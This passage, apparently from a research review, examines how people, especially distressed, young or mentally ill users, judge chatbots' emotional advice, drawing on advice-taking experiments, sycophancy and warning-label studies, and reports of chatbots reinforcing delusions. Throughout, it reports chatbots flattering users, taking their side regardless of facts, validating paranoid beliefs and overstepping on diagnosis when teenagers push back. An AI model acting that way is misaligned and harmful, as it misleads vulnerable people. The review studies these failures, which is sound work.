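Users' approval of an answer does not automatically mean that training will reinforce it, either. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 invented conversations designed to draw disempowering answers from a chatbot, and the preference model scored them. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger groups did not much change the share of disempowering answers.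 The preference model did not favour such answers, as users apparently do, but it did little to discourage them.

### When the user is right

A competent adviser would sometimes agree with the user. Suppose the woman's sister had left a voicemail accusing her of killing their father. It would be fair to call that cruel, and suggesting the sister was "barely coping" might sound like an excuse for it. Someone whose partner controls their money and friendships may have spent years hearing that they are the problem. A chatbot that keeps offering the partner's point of view could add to the harm.

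This possibility also complicates the study of real conversations. One pattern the study flagged was Claude calling a user's partner "abusive" or "manipulative". The analysis used only the transcripts, so it could not establish whether the description was true. Some users who gave those conversations a thumbs-up may have been rightly grateful that somebody had finally said it. Sharma and colleagues themselves argue that in an acute crisis, safety and support should come before encouraging users to make their own judgments.

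In the live experiment, both chatbots' instructions determined their verdicts before the participant typed anything, so the verdicts did not depend on whether the participant was in the right. A chatbot's agreement is useful to someone who has been wronged only if the chatbot would not also have agreed with someone who hadn't been.

The chatbot often has too little information to identify which of the two it is talking to, but it can make its agreement conditional on the facts. For example, it can reply, "If she said that to you at the funeral, it was cruel." This supports the woman if the remark was made, and leaves her to decide whether that happened.

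## How distress changes the judgement

A woman who buried her father nine days ago tells a chatbot about her sister, and it replies, "If she said that to you at the funeral, it was cruel." To judge this reply, she has to work out what her sister said and what it meant while she is grieving. Most people in the experiments described so far were not under that kind of strain, because they judged responses to a stranger's problem or a fairly minor one of their own. Distress could make people more careful, because more depends on the answer, or more willing to accept whatever they read.

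### Anxiety and a stranger's advice

Psychologists often study advice with simple estimates, because these show exactly how far a person moves. The participant makes a guess, sees an adviser's guess and then answers again. The measure is

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}|}$$

Someone who guesses that a man weighs 150 pounds, sees an estimate of 170 and settles on 160 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. That is about right if the adviser knows as much as they do, but most people give advice less weight. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found that people normally distinguish between advisers, though only moderately. The average weight was 0.32 for advisers whose description suggested poor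 advice, 0.37 for neutral descriptions and 0.48 for advisers who sounded good.

*Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) reports eight experiments on how anxiety affects people's use of advice. In one, 102 students estimated the weights of three strangers from photographs and earned a dollar for each answer within ten pounds. They then watched a film clip of either a mountain-climbing accident or fish on a coral reef, and could choose to see another participant's guesses before answering again. Of those who watched the accident, 90% chose to see the guesses, compared with 72% of the others. Among the students who saw the guesses, the anxious group gave them a weight of 0.55 in their new answers, compared with 0.39 for the calm group.

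The advice was within 5% of the true weight, so the anxious students were right to use it. Other experiments in the series tested whether anxious people would also use poor advice. Participants wrote about a time they had felt very anxious or about a typical evening, then saw an adviser's estimates of how much money was in jars of coins.

| What made the advice better or worse | Measure | Calm: better / worse | Anxious: better / worse |
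|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate was reasonable or far too high | Rated quality (1 to 7) | 5.44 / 3.86 | 5.56 / 5.29 |
| The adviser had been accurate 80% or 50% of the time | Weight of advice | 0.34 / 0.11 | 0.56 / 0.60 |
| The adviser was paid for accuracy or for getting a high answer | Weight of advice | 0.34 / 0.15 | 0.58 / 0.61 |

Calm participants rated the worse advice lower each time, but anxious participants hardly did. On these figures, anxiety made people more willing to accept advice in general and worse at telling good advice from bad. The second effect goes beyond what Locke and Robinson found in their tone experiment, where anxious volunteers differed mainly in their threshold.

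In the bottom two rows, however, the estimates were the same whether the adviser sounded good or bad. Those experiments tested whether anxious people heed a warning about the source, which is more like heeding a chatbot's disclaimer than noticing a flaw in its reply. Another experiment, with 189 students, changed the advice itself, making some estimates far too high and others far too low. Calm students gave the extreme estimates less weight and anxious students did not, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

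### Anger and gratitude

Some kinds of distress may make people less receptive to advice. Gino and Schweitzer (2008), in *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love*, used the same task of guessing weights with 109 students. They used film clips to make some participants angry (a man being treated unfairly) and others grateful (a man receiving an unexpected favour from his colleagues), while a third group watched a neutral clip of fish. Angry participants gave the advice a weight of 0.17, neutral ones 0.27 and grateful ones 0.55. A second experiment with 107 people produced almost the same figures.

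The second experiment also measured how much participants trusted the adviser, a stranger whose estimates they had not yet seen. Grateful participants were more confident that this stranger would, for example, repay a $40 loan. The advice was again good, so the grateful participants in the first experiment had the smallest average error (13.6 pounds, against 19.4 for the angry ones). Gino and Schweitzer point out that the same readiness to take advice could make people less accurate if the advice were bad.

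The woman might be angry with her sister, anxious about losing her and grateful for a kind reply in the same conversation. Going by these experiments, her anger would make her resist advice, and her anxiety and gratitude would make her accept it. The experiments did not test grief. Gratitude may be the most relevant feeling because a chatbot can produce it. A sympathetic first message might make her more willing to accept what the next one claims about her sister.

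### How far to rely on these experiments

There are serious reasons for caution about the experiments on advice. In 2021, Gino was accused of fabricating data in at least four studies, which she denies. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. In November 2026, a federal judge dismissed all eight claims in her lawsuit against the university (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). She has since asked the judge to reconsider one of those claims (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). Neither report links the accusations to the advice experiments.

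Gino's co-authors cannot check those experiments, though. Brooks and Schweitzer both state on Many Co-Authors, a website that records who handled the data in her joint papers, that she was involved in collecting data for five of the eight anxiety experiments, and that they do not know whether she was for the other three. Neither has the data needed to reproduce any of the results. Schweitzer's entry for the 2008 paper states that Gino was involved in collecting the data for both experiments and that he never had the raw data.

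The effects are also very large for a film clip of less than four minutes. Gratitude doubled the weight people gave to advice, and the three emotions accounted for 61% of the variation in trust. The anxiety paper, as reprinted in Brooks's dissertation, *Worry at Work* (2013), also contains at least one inconsistency. In the text of one experiment, anxious participants are less confident, but in the printed averages they are more confident (3.62 against 3.00). This may be only a misprint.

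Later research has tended to take the findings as given. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, for example, lists anxiety, gratitude and anger as known influences on advice-taking, but such citations add no evidence. The original experiments are too shaky to establish that anxious people are worse at recognising bad advice, though the idea is plausible and important enough to test again, preferably with chatbots.

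### What people did with a chatbot's advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) studied people with problems of their own. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Participants chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about that topic. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing an issue in that area with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, about 95% returned and reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

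Of those who had discussed a personal issue, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, who had talked about a hobby and also received suggestions, 59.5% said the same. Because so many people reported following suggestions even after talking about a hobby, the difference of 16 percentage points is a better measure of what was distinctive about personal advice than the 75.6% itself.

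The researchers also varied the chatbot's instructions. When it had the participant's background details and questionnaire answers, 77.7% of participants followed its advice, compared with 73.6% without them. Instructions to give more specific advice or to put more emphasis on safety made no clear difference to how many people followed the advice.

To see whether people were more careful with serious problems, the team combined participants' ratings of severity with a language model's. People were most likely to follow advice about problems of intermediate severity. They were least likely to follow it when the problem was very severe, but even then 62% did.

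If distress simply made people more compliant, those with the worst problems should have followed the most advice. This is a weak test, though, because the problems weren't randomly assigned and someone with a severe problem may not feel anxious during the conversation. Advice about a severe problem may also be harder to carry out within three weeks, since leaving a job or a marriage takes longer than taking up walking.

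Luettgau and colleagues found that advice on personal issues brought no lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies. They combined ten questionnaires, on topics such as mood, sleep and anxiety, into one well-being score. People who had discussed a personal issue scored slightly lower immediately after the conversation than those who had discussed a hobby, and the difference had gone by the follow-up. Personalised advice led to slightly higher scores at follow-up than non-personalised advice, but not higher than the hobby group's.

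People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't. The same was true in the hobby group, so perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow suggestions and feel better. About 6% to 8% of participants got clearly worse on short tests for depression and anxiety, at similar rates in every group. All the participants talked to a chatbot, so the study cannot show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

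### Why following the advice was not a mistake

Luettgau and colleagues found that people followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice, and are concerned that this may be a "miscalibration". But calibrated trust depends on how good the advice is, not on the stakes, so the 62% does not prove that people in serious trouble will believe anything. If a chatbot tells someone with chest pain to see a doctor, the seriousness of the problem is a reason to do it. High stakes are also a reason to check advice more carefully before acting, but the study did not measure whether people checked.

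Most of the advice also seems to have been acceptable. A program checked every reply before the participant saw it, and the chatbot rewrote any that the program flagged as harmful. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies and judged that 0.09% of everything the chatbot had written was potentially harmful. Without this check, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such reply.

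The study recorded how often people accepted sound advice but included almost no harmful advice for them to reject. Users who follow any advice would therefore have behaved almost the same as users who follow only good advice.

The low rate of harm doesn't mean the advice was competent, either. The researchers reviewed only the replies the program had flagged, so the 0.09% leaves out any harmful ones it missed. The professionals whose ratings trained the program agreed poorly about what was harmful, with kappas from 0.11 to 0.35. The team then removed the least reliable raters and the most disputed examples, so the program learned mainly from clearer cases. It might well have passed a reply that treated a guess about a sister's motives as fact.

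Participants also self-reported whether they followed the advice. Some may have remembered their behaviour too favourably, or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

### Four ways distress could affect judgement

A loss of confidence is the explanation with the most evidence. In Gino and colleagues' experiments, anxious people were less sure of their own judgement, and this statistically explained much of the extra weight they gave to advice. However, the researchers measured confidence without directly changing it, so it may have fallen alongside the change in advice-taking without causing it. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* provides separate support, finding that people's confidence in their first decision and their trust in the advice together predict how far they discount it. If grief weakens the woman's confidence in what she knows about her sister, she loses her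 main advantage over the chatbot.

Anxiety might also narrow a reader's attention, so that she misses a flaw she would otherwise have seen. Gino and colleagues tested this with the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in, even when the word names a different colour, such as "red" printed in yellow. Anxious participants took on average 8.3 seconds longer over the mismatched words than the matched ones, compared with 3.9 seconds for calm participants. But the people who slowed down more did not give advice more weight.

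That result may not carry over to chatbots, because a single number takes little attention to read, but a chatbot's reply may run to hundreds of words. A reader has to keep the whole reply in mind to notice that it includes no question about safety, and that could be much harder for someone who is frightened or exhausted.

A third possibility is that people accept a reply because it brings relief, but the evidence for this is indirect and mixed. In Luettgau and colleagues' study, a chatbot's overall sycophancy had no clear relation to whether people followed its advice. An exploratory analysis of the components of sycophancy found that people were more likely to follow advice from a chatbot that flattered them or seemed to seek their approval. But they were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which is less likely to be what they were hoping to hear. These findings are all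 correlations, and someone looking for reassurance may both prompt more flattery from the chatbot and be readier to act on its advice.

Many distressed users have nobody else to ask, as The Jed Foundation's survey found among young people. This leaves them without a friend who might question whether something was actually said, though it may not affect how good a reply looks to them. The survey did not test whether isolated users are worse at judging replies than other users.

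Distress can affect the reply as well as the user's judgement of it. In Chi and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 endorsed users' messages more when they vented than when they asked for advice, so a user too upset to question her own account may also get a less critical reply.

### What distressed users can report

Researchers can ask users what went wrong without exposing anyone to new harm. People with mental health conditions know things that no outside rater does, such as whether a reply felt dismissive or a breathing exercise made their panic worse. But users can report only the failures they noticed. None of Luettgau and colleagues' participants reported harmful or distressing content. This is reassuring about blatant failures, though the filter should have removed most of those anyway. It is much less reassuring about subtle failures, which users can more easily miss.

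Users tend to notice a chatbot's failures when they are unpleasant. A person who mentions suicide is likely to feel abandoned if the chatbot stops engaging. Users are less likely to notice failures that feel like help. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder who gets the same reassurance for the tenth time may well describe the chatbot as patient, and a person with a delusion may be grateful that their belief is finally being taken seriously.

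Suppose that, of 1,000 users, 50 get a cold reply and 200 get one that feeds their worry by reassuring them. If 80% of the first group and 10% of the second notice the problem, researchers will hear 40 complaints about coldness and 20 about reassurance, although reassurance was the problem four times as often. A developer who relied on these complaints might make the chatbot more reassuring.

Users sometimes recognise a failure later. Some Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study regretted sending a message it had written for them, after something prompted the regret, such as the other person's reaction. If the woman stops writing to her sister, there may be no reaction to learn from. Complaints can also be mistaken, since someone who is very low may hear a fair question as an accusation. To find out how often users miss failures or complain without cause, researchers would need clinicians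 to assess the same conversations, including those nobody complained about.

### Testing without causing harm

The most direct experiment would give distressed people good or bad replies at random and record which ones they accepted. Researchers cannot do this if a bad reply might lead someone to hurt themselves or break with their family. Explaining the deception afterwards may be too late, because a person can act on a message within minutes. Warning participants beforehand would protect them better, but it would also prompt them to look for faults, and users at home get no such warning. Luettgau and colleagues did not vary the stakes or the severity of the problems, and note that doing so would be "ethically very challenging".

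Before their five-day study of relationship advice, Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day pilot with 119 people and saw that the chatbot sometimes escalated the emotion in a conversation. They rewrote its instructions for every group before the main study, which had 992 participants. This was the right decision, because researchers have a duty to step in even when a failure is accidental, but it made the main study less able to show how users respond to escalation.

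Researchers can avoid much of the risk, though each way of doing so gives up something:

- They can move the bad advice to a harmless task. After the last relationship conversation, Akbulut and colleagues gave participants a separate task about unusual uses for a household item, to see whether they would accept impossible suggestions from the AI. This can test whether people rely on a chatbot too much, but not whether they notice bad advice about a relationship.
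- They can keep the problems small, as Cheng and colleagues did by asking about fairly minor conflicts. The results may not apply to a person in crisis.
- They can use only replies that clinicians consider safe, and leave something useful out of some of them. The woman might get a kind reply that never asks what her sister said, rate it, and then see the missing question straight away. This would test whether users notice omissions, but not whether they notice dangerous advice.
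- They can study conversations that have already taken place, with users and clinicians judging them separately. By then, the user may be calmer and may know how things turned out.

A study that used only safe replies could also test the effect of distress fairly directly. The same people could judge complete and incomplete replies to their own problems on a bad day and again on a better one, with a clinician available both times. If they accepted more replies of both kinds on the bad day, that would suggest distress lowers their standard for accepting a reply, whereas accepting more of only the incomplete ones would suggest it makes them worse at telling the two apart.

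## Which users judge better or worse

Distress usually passes, but users also differ in lasting ways, such as age, training and mental health. A group may trust chatbots more than others do without being any worse at judging them. Suppose teenagers accepted 90% of good replies and 60% of bad ones, while adults accepted 75% and 35%. The teenagers would be much more trusting, but both groups would tell good replies from bad about equally well (a *d′* of about 1). To find out whether two groups differ in this ability, researchers need to show both the same replies of known quality. Most studies have measured only trust or preference.

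### Teenagers and young adults

Young, Jawara and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of AI in Peer Support for Young People*, asked 622 Americans aged 18 to 24 to imagine that a friend had messaged them for support about a relationship, suicidal thoughts, self-expression or physical health. Participants rated four replies to each message without knowing their sources. The replies came from a peer, a clinical psychologist, a researcher following a crisis line's training materials (the "adult mentor") and GPT-3.5.

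Participants liked the AI's replies best on three of the topics, with averages from 3.63 to 3.71 out of 5. On suicidal thoughts, they liked the AI's reply least (2.82) and the adult mentor's most (3.59). This doesn't clearly show that young people can spot a poor AI answer when it matters, because their judgments only partly matched those of clinicians. The AI had said that it couldn't provide the help needed and had suggested a mental health professional. Most participants who commented on this found it dismissive, and clinicians also worry about chatbots that withdraw when someone mentions suicide. There was less agreement about the psychologist's reply, which many participants found intrusive because it immediately tried to establish whether the friend was safe. That is what a reply should do under a rubric like VERA-MH.

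Participants liked the AI's reply about the relationship best of the four replies and rated it the least problematic, although at least one noticed that it "accuses the ex without listening to his side of the story". The reply about the cruel sister has the same flaw.

Young and colleagues' study can't show whether young adults judge replies better or worse than other people, because it included no older people for comparison and only one reply from each source on each topic. The researchers also excluded under-18s to avoid exposing them to the topic of suicide.

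In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) did study children, using a milder problem. They showed 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 two conversations in which a student felt ignored in a group project. Both chatbots encouraged the student to speak to the group. The "relational" one wrote things like "I care, and I'm always here to listen", while the "transparent" one mentioned that AI has no feelings and kept an informational tone.

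| Children's rating (1 to 5) | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Can be trusted | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in helpfulness ratings in their adjusted analysis, so they report that the children found both styles similarly helpful. But the gap in helpfulness is larger than the gap in trust, and it would also be significant in a simple comparison of the published averages. The relational style seems to have raised every rating. The experiment shows that style can make children more trusting, but it can't show whether style makes them worse at noticing a poor reply, because neither chatbot gave bad advice.

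Two-thirds of the children who expressed a preference chose the relational chatbot, compared with just over half of the parents, who were choosing for their child. Children who preferred the relational chatbot scored higher for anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one (51.3 against 44.9), and lower for the quality of their family relationships. The paper describes the relational style as especially appealing to vulnerable adolescents, but the average on this anxiety scale is 50. The children who preferred the relational chatbot were therefore about as anxious as most children, while the 35 or so who preferred the transparent one were less anxious than average.

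### Whether trust carries over from homework

Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) argues that teenagers may trust a chatbot's mental health advice because the chatbot is good at homework. Its assessors, working with Stanford psychiatrists, held test conversations with four chatbots about conditions including anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis. The chatbots often missed warning signs, especially in long conversations. The assessors did not test any teenagers, so the claim about trust is their inference. The document states it as a possibility in one place and as a fact in others.

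It is plausible that teenagers' trust in a chatbot carries over from homework to emotional support, but two findings give reason for doubt. The adolescents in *From Efficiency to Meaning* (2026) had considerable trust in AI for health information, yet were evenly divided about receiving emotional support from it. In Landes and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot's earlier nonsense did not weaken the effect of its next piece of advice, so a good record at homework may not strengthen that effect. A direct test would have teenagers watch a chatbot do well or badly at maths, then judge its good and bad replies about a friendship.

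Scepticism may not make teenagers safer. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with users aged 13 to 17. When the simulated teenager pushed back on an answer, the chatbots became 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to overstep on diagnosis, medication or substance misuse, unless they had instructions for talking to teenagers. A teenager who wrongly doubts a sound answer could therefore lead the chatbot to give a worse one by pushing back.

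### Older adults

The little evidence available doesn't suggest that older people are easily misled. *When AI Persuades* (2026) found that older people's trust fell more than younger people's when an AI's explanations were misleading, which suggests they were better at telling good explanations from bad, though the study didn't use an emotional setting. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) compared 74 older and 56 younger adults on moral dilemmas. The two groups trusted AI about equally, but the older adults were more confident in their own moral judgements. People who are sure of their first answer tend to discount advice, so this confidence might protect older adults from bad advice but also make them ignore good advice.

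Age is hard to separate from experience with LLMs. In that study, 84% of the younger adults had used one before, compared with 12% of the older adults. Older people who use chatbots for emotional support may also differ a lot from those who don't.

Knowledge of the subject may matter more than either. In interviews for *We need to avail ourselves of GenAI to enhance knowledge distribution* (2025), a retired eye doctor read a chatbot's answer about dry eyes and judged it very good. Few users have the knowledge to check an answer that way.

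### Knowing about AI

Most research on AI literacy relies on people's ratings of their own knowledge instead of testing them. *Psychological predictors of continued ChatGPT use among university students* used a questionnaire that includes the statement "I can assess the trustworthiness of the information ChatGPT provides". Someone who believes everything ChatGPT writes could honestly agree. The scale in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) includes a statement about always following ethical principles when using AI, which has little to do with knowledge. The 121 participants rated themselves 5.17 out of 7 on average.

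Self-ratings have a mixed record as predictors. In the two experiments by Yazan and colleagues, people who rated their literacy higher were better at rejecting a chatbot's wrong facts but, if anything, more easily persuaded by its arguments. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI skills did not predict how carefully they used a chatbot in a science task or how well they did. Self-rated health literacy also did not predict trust in medical advice in Denecke and Gabarron's study. These scales did not test people's actual knowledge, so the results don't show that knowledge is useless.

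A proper test would have questions with right answers, such as whether a chatbot that agrees with one side of a quarrel might also have agreed with the other. Researchers could then see whether people who score higher are better at telling good emotional replies from bad. They may not be, because general knowledge about AI could make users stricter without making them more discerning. If the woman knows that chatbots tend to agree with their users, she may discount the word "cruel" even when it is deserved.

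People's attitudes to AI more clearly predict how much a chatbot influences them. Cheng and colleagues tested whether participants' characteristics changed how much a sycophantic chatbot affected them. Only attitude to AI made a reliable difference after correction for the number of tests. The more favourable people's attitude was, the more the chatbot's verdict affected how right they felt. Experience of using AI made no reliable difference. People who favour AI may have been more responsive to whichever verdict they got, flattering or critical, so the result doesn't show that they are more easily flattered.

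In Enock and Margetts' British survey, men were consistently more enthusiastic about chatbots than women, although women were more likely to use them for emotional support. The survey did not test how well either group judged the chatbots' advice.

### Clinical training and experience of therapy

Training in what to say to a suicidal person seems to improve judgement. The American counsellors scored better on the SIRI-2 test after a course in suicide intervention. This evidence is stronger than most on the subject because the test has an answer key, although the replies being judged came from human clinicians.

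Clinical training makes less difference to overall ratings. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* compared how young people and health professionals in Norway rated ChatGPT's answers. The young people rated them slightly higher on most measures, but none of the differences was significant after correction, and both groups were equally likely to recommend them. The professionals were more critical in their written comments, objecting to answers that were too long, too factual or full of difficult words. These complaints probably reflect the guidelines of the advice service that supplied the questions. The professionals may have noticed more faults than the young people did but given them little weight, or the answers may have been good enough to satisfy both groups.

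Clinicians may judge AI advice more strictly for some conditions than for others. In *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT as a digital advisor*, 20 psychologists and junior doctors tried ChatGPT on crisis scenarios. Those with a psychosis scenario rated the appropriateness of its advice 7.7 out of 10, compared with 8.4 for depression and 9.0 for adjustment disorder (a strong reaction to a stressful event). The clinicians may have been stricter about psychosis, or the advice may have been worse. Nobody without training rated the same conversations, so the ratings don't show whether clinicians judge differently from other users.

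*Understanding psychiatrist readiness for AI* found that psychiatrists who had received training in AI were more confident that AI would become important in mental health care, but the survey did not test whether they were better at recognising its mistakes.

It is an open question whether people who have been in therapy are better at judging a chatbot's replies. They have experienced being asked a good question instead of being given advice, so they might notice when a chatbot only gives advice. They might also have learned to expect warmth and take it as a sign of skill. Researchers know more about whether such people use chatbots. *LLMs for health* (2026) cites a finding that people who had already discussed their mental health with a doctor were more likely to use AI for it.

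### Delusional beliefs

Some mental health conditions could affect the judgement a user needs to assess a reply. Someone with a delusion holds a false belief with great conviction and may judge a reply by whether it fits that belief. They would then accept replies that confirm the delusion and reject those that gently question it. On that subject they would distinguish competent replies from incompetent ones worse than chance, with a negative *d′*, though they might judge replies on other subjects, such as a quarrel at work, as well as anyone.

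*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes how a chatbot could make this worse. Folie à deux is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. When a user voices a suspicion and the chatbot validates it, the user becomes more certain and writes with more certainty. The chatbot's next reply depends on the whole conversation so far, so it is likely to validate the suspicion more strongly too.

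People with psychosis may be especially easy to mislead with true points chosen to fit a suspicion, because many form confident beliefs on little evidence, a tendency psychologists call jumping to conclusions. Dohnány and colleagues also suggest that people with autistic traits may be more inclined to see a chatbot as human, and that people with social anxiety may prefer it to people who could reject them, which leaves fewer people to question a mistaken belief. However, the paper also cites a study in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes of belief better than seeing it as conscious.

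The paper's data come entirely from simulation. GPT-4o-mini, a small model that newer ones have replaced, played both the user and the chatbot in 300 conversations. Each began with the user wondering whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch. The researchers varied the user's level of paranoia and gave the chatbot one of six characters, from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Another copy of the model rated every message for paranoia. A more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply, with coefficients of 0.37 for the chatbot's effect on the user and 0.45 for the user's effect on the chatbot.

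This shows that the loop can arise when one model plays both parts, with some of the paranoia written into its instructions. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show how a person with psychosis would respond. Their only evidence from patients is that two of the team, who work in British mental health clinics, report seeing similar dynamics in people with emerging psychosis or mania, but they give no numbers.

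### What patient records add

Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, reports that researchers at Aarhus University searched thousands of Danish psychiatric records and found 181 notes mentioning chatbots, about 126 patients. For 38 of these patients the notes suggested possible harm, including 11 whose delusions seemed to have worsened. Because staff did not have to ask about chatbots, the records probably miss many cases of chatbot use, including harmless ones, so 38 out of 126 is not the rate of harm among patients who use chatbots. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at the university, argues that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness.

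Case reports cover fewer people in more detail. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on excerpts from a patient's conversations, in which the chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. However, drugs had brought on the episode, and he might have believed the same things without a chatbot. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old with a first episode of psychosis who had improved little after six weeks of medication and was spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. The illness could have led to the chatbot use instead of the other way round.

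*The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that such evidence can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but cannot establish that they do. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on the subject. Six were conceptual, and one tested chatbots on invented cases. None of this work measured whether patients can tell a good reply from a bad one.

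### Compulsions and eating disorders

Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may judge a reply by whether it ends their distress, even though that relief leads them to ask again. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* extends this reasoning to related conditions. People with body dysmorphic disorder, who are preoccupied with flaws in their appearance, can upload photographs and ask about them as often as they like. Someone who hoards can get an endless list of things to check before throwing anything away. The paper is theoretical, not a study of patients.

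Interviews suggest that people with OCD often recognise when their behaviour is compulsive. In *Interactions of Technology and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Symptomatology in Adults*, a participant blamed their "OCD brain" for hours of daily research into diet after seeing a video. The interviews covered search engines and social media more than chatbots, but they raise the possibility that someone can know another reassurance won't help and still ask for it. Teaching such a person to spot bad replies would not solve the problem, because they already judge the replies well but have difficulty acting on that judgement.

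The evidence on eating disorders is even thinner. The Danish records include patients whose eating disorders seemed to get worse, but a few notes can't show how those patients judged what they read. Someone determined to lose weight might rate a strict diet plan highly because it is precise and does what they asked. Such a user could understand the reply completely and still approve of it, because their goal conflicts with the clinician's standard.

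People with a mental health diagnosis can still judge some aspects of AI support well. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) asked people with suicidal thoughts or other mental health concerns how important different kinds of support were to them and how often AI had helped with each. The gap between importance and help was largest for staying safe from urges to harm themselves and smallest for solving practical problems. This fits the clinical tests, in which chatbots did worse at guiding people to safety than at avoiding harmful content. About 80% also viewed chatbots' suggestions of professional or crisis help favourably. The young adults shown GPT-3.5's referral disliked it, though wording may explain the difference.

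Vulnerable users may also receive more bad replies. In simulations reported in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), chatbots behaved in more concerning ways towards users with a mental health vulnerability than towards users without one. Vulnerable users would then accept more bad replies even if they judged replies as well as everyone else.

### Language, culture and isolation

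*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested community health workers in India, and is one of the few studies outside Europe and North America to measure how well people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The odds that the workers would trust a chatbot's advice were 3.9 times as high when it was correct, which corresponds to a *d′* of roughly 0.8, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 1.3. The advice was about health, in which the workers had some training, and the study had no comparison group from another country.

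Other studies record only attitudes. *Exploring Students' Perceptions and Usage of Artificial Intelligence in Supporting Mental Health* found that 8.6% of 220 students in Qatar had good confidence in using AI for psychotherapy. *I Said Things I Needed to Hear Myself* (2025) reports interviews with volunteer peer supporters in Singapore, who were open to AI but wary of simulated empathy, and felt they knew the difference between simulated and real empathy. Readers elsewhere who felt the same might be mistaken, since people in the blind tests could barely tell who had written a reply.

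Culture also affects what counts as a good reply. If the woman's family expects the younger sister to make the first move after a quarrel, advice to give her sister space could do harm that only someone from that family would foresee. A rater from another culture might treat her rejection of the advice as poor judgment.

It is also unknown whether lonely people are worse at judging replies. In Kim and colleagues' study, isolation was only weakly related to which chatbot children preferred, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

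The experiments that used replies of known quality mostly recruited adults in the United States, Britain and a few other European countries. They left out children in serious distress, most people over 65, people with psychosis, OCD or eating disorders, and people who read with difficulty. People who write to a chatbot in their second language are another large gap. They might find a fluent reply less persuasive because it takes more effort to read, or they might be more impressed by it and less likely to notice when a word such as "cruel" is stronger than the facts support.

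## What helps people tell good responses from bad

Developers can change what appears alongside a reply, and teachers can show people what to look for. These aids improve judgement if they increase the rejection rate for bad replies more than for good ones. If both rates rise by about the same amount, people have only become warier.

An interface can improve people's decisions without helping them tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several interfaces for an AI adviser that was right 75% of the time. People followed 68% of its correct advice and 56% of its wrong advice with one interface, and 77% and 65% with a richer one. On those figures, their share of right decisions rose from about 62% to 67% because they deferred more often to an adviser that was usually right. The same change would have made their decisions worse if the adviser had usually been wrong.

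### Warnings

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the warning experiment closest to real use. In it, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that always took their side. Some saw no banner, some saw "This chatbot is AI, not human", and others saw a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". For some of that last group, the banner added that this harms relationships and well-being.

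The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did not significantly change how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of a chatbot without reducing its influence.

The results support a weaker conclusion. The stronger warnings reduced people's sense of being in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as much as they reduced the chatbot's perceived objectivity (0.11). These changes were all below 0.15, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect that would matter, though the true effect could be as large as 0.20. The difference between the two kinds of change may be due to chance. Everyone also used the same flattering chatbot, so the warnings might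 have made people discount a fair one just as much.

A warning worked much better against political persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk to chatbots set up to change their views. A short notice that LLMs can be prompted to persuade, and may present information selectively, cut the change in people's views by 48%. Their general trust in AI did not fall significantly. But none of the chatbots was balanced, so this experiment also doesn't show whether people became more discerning.

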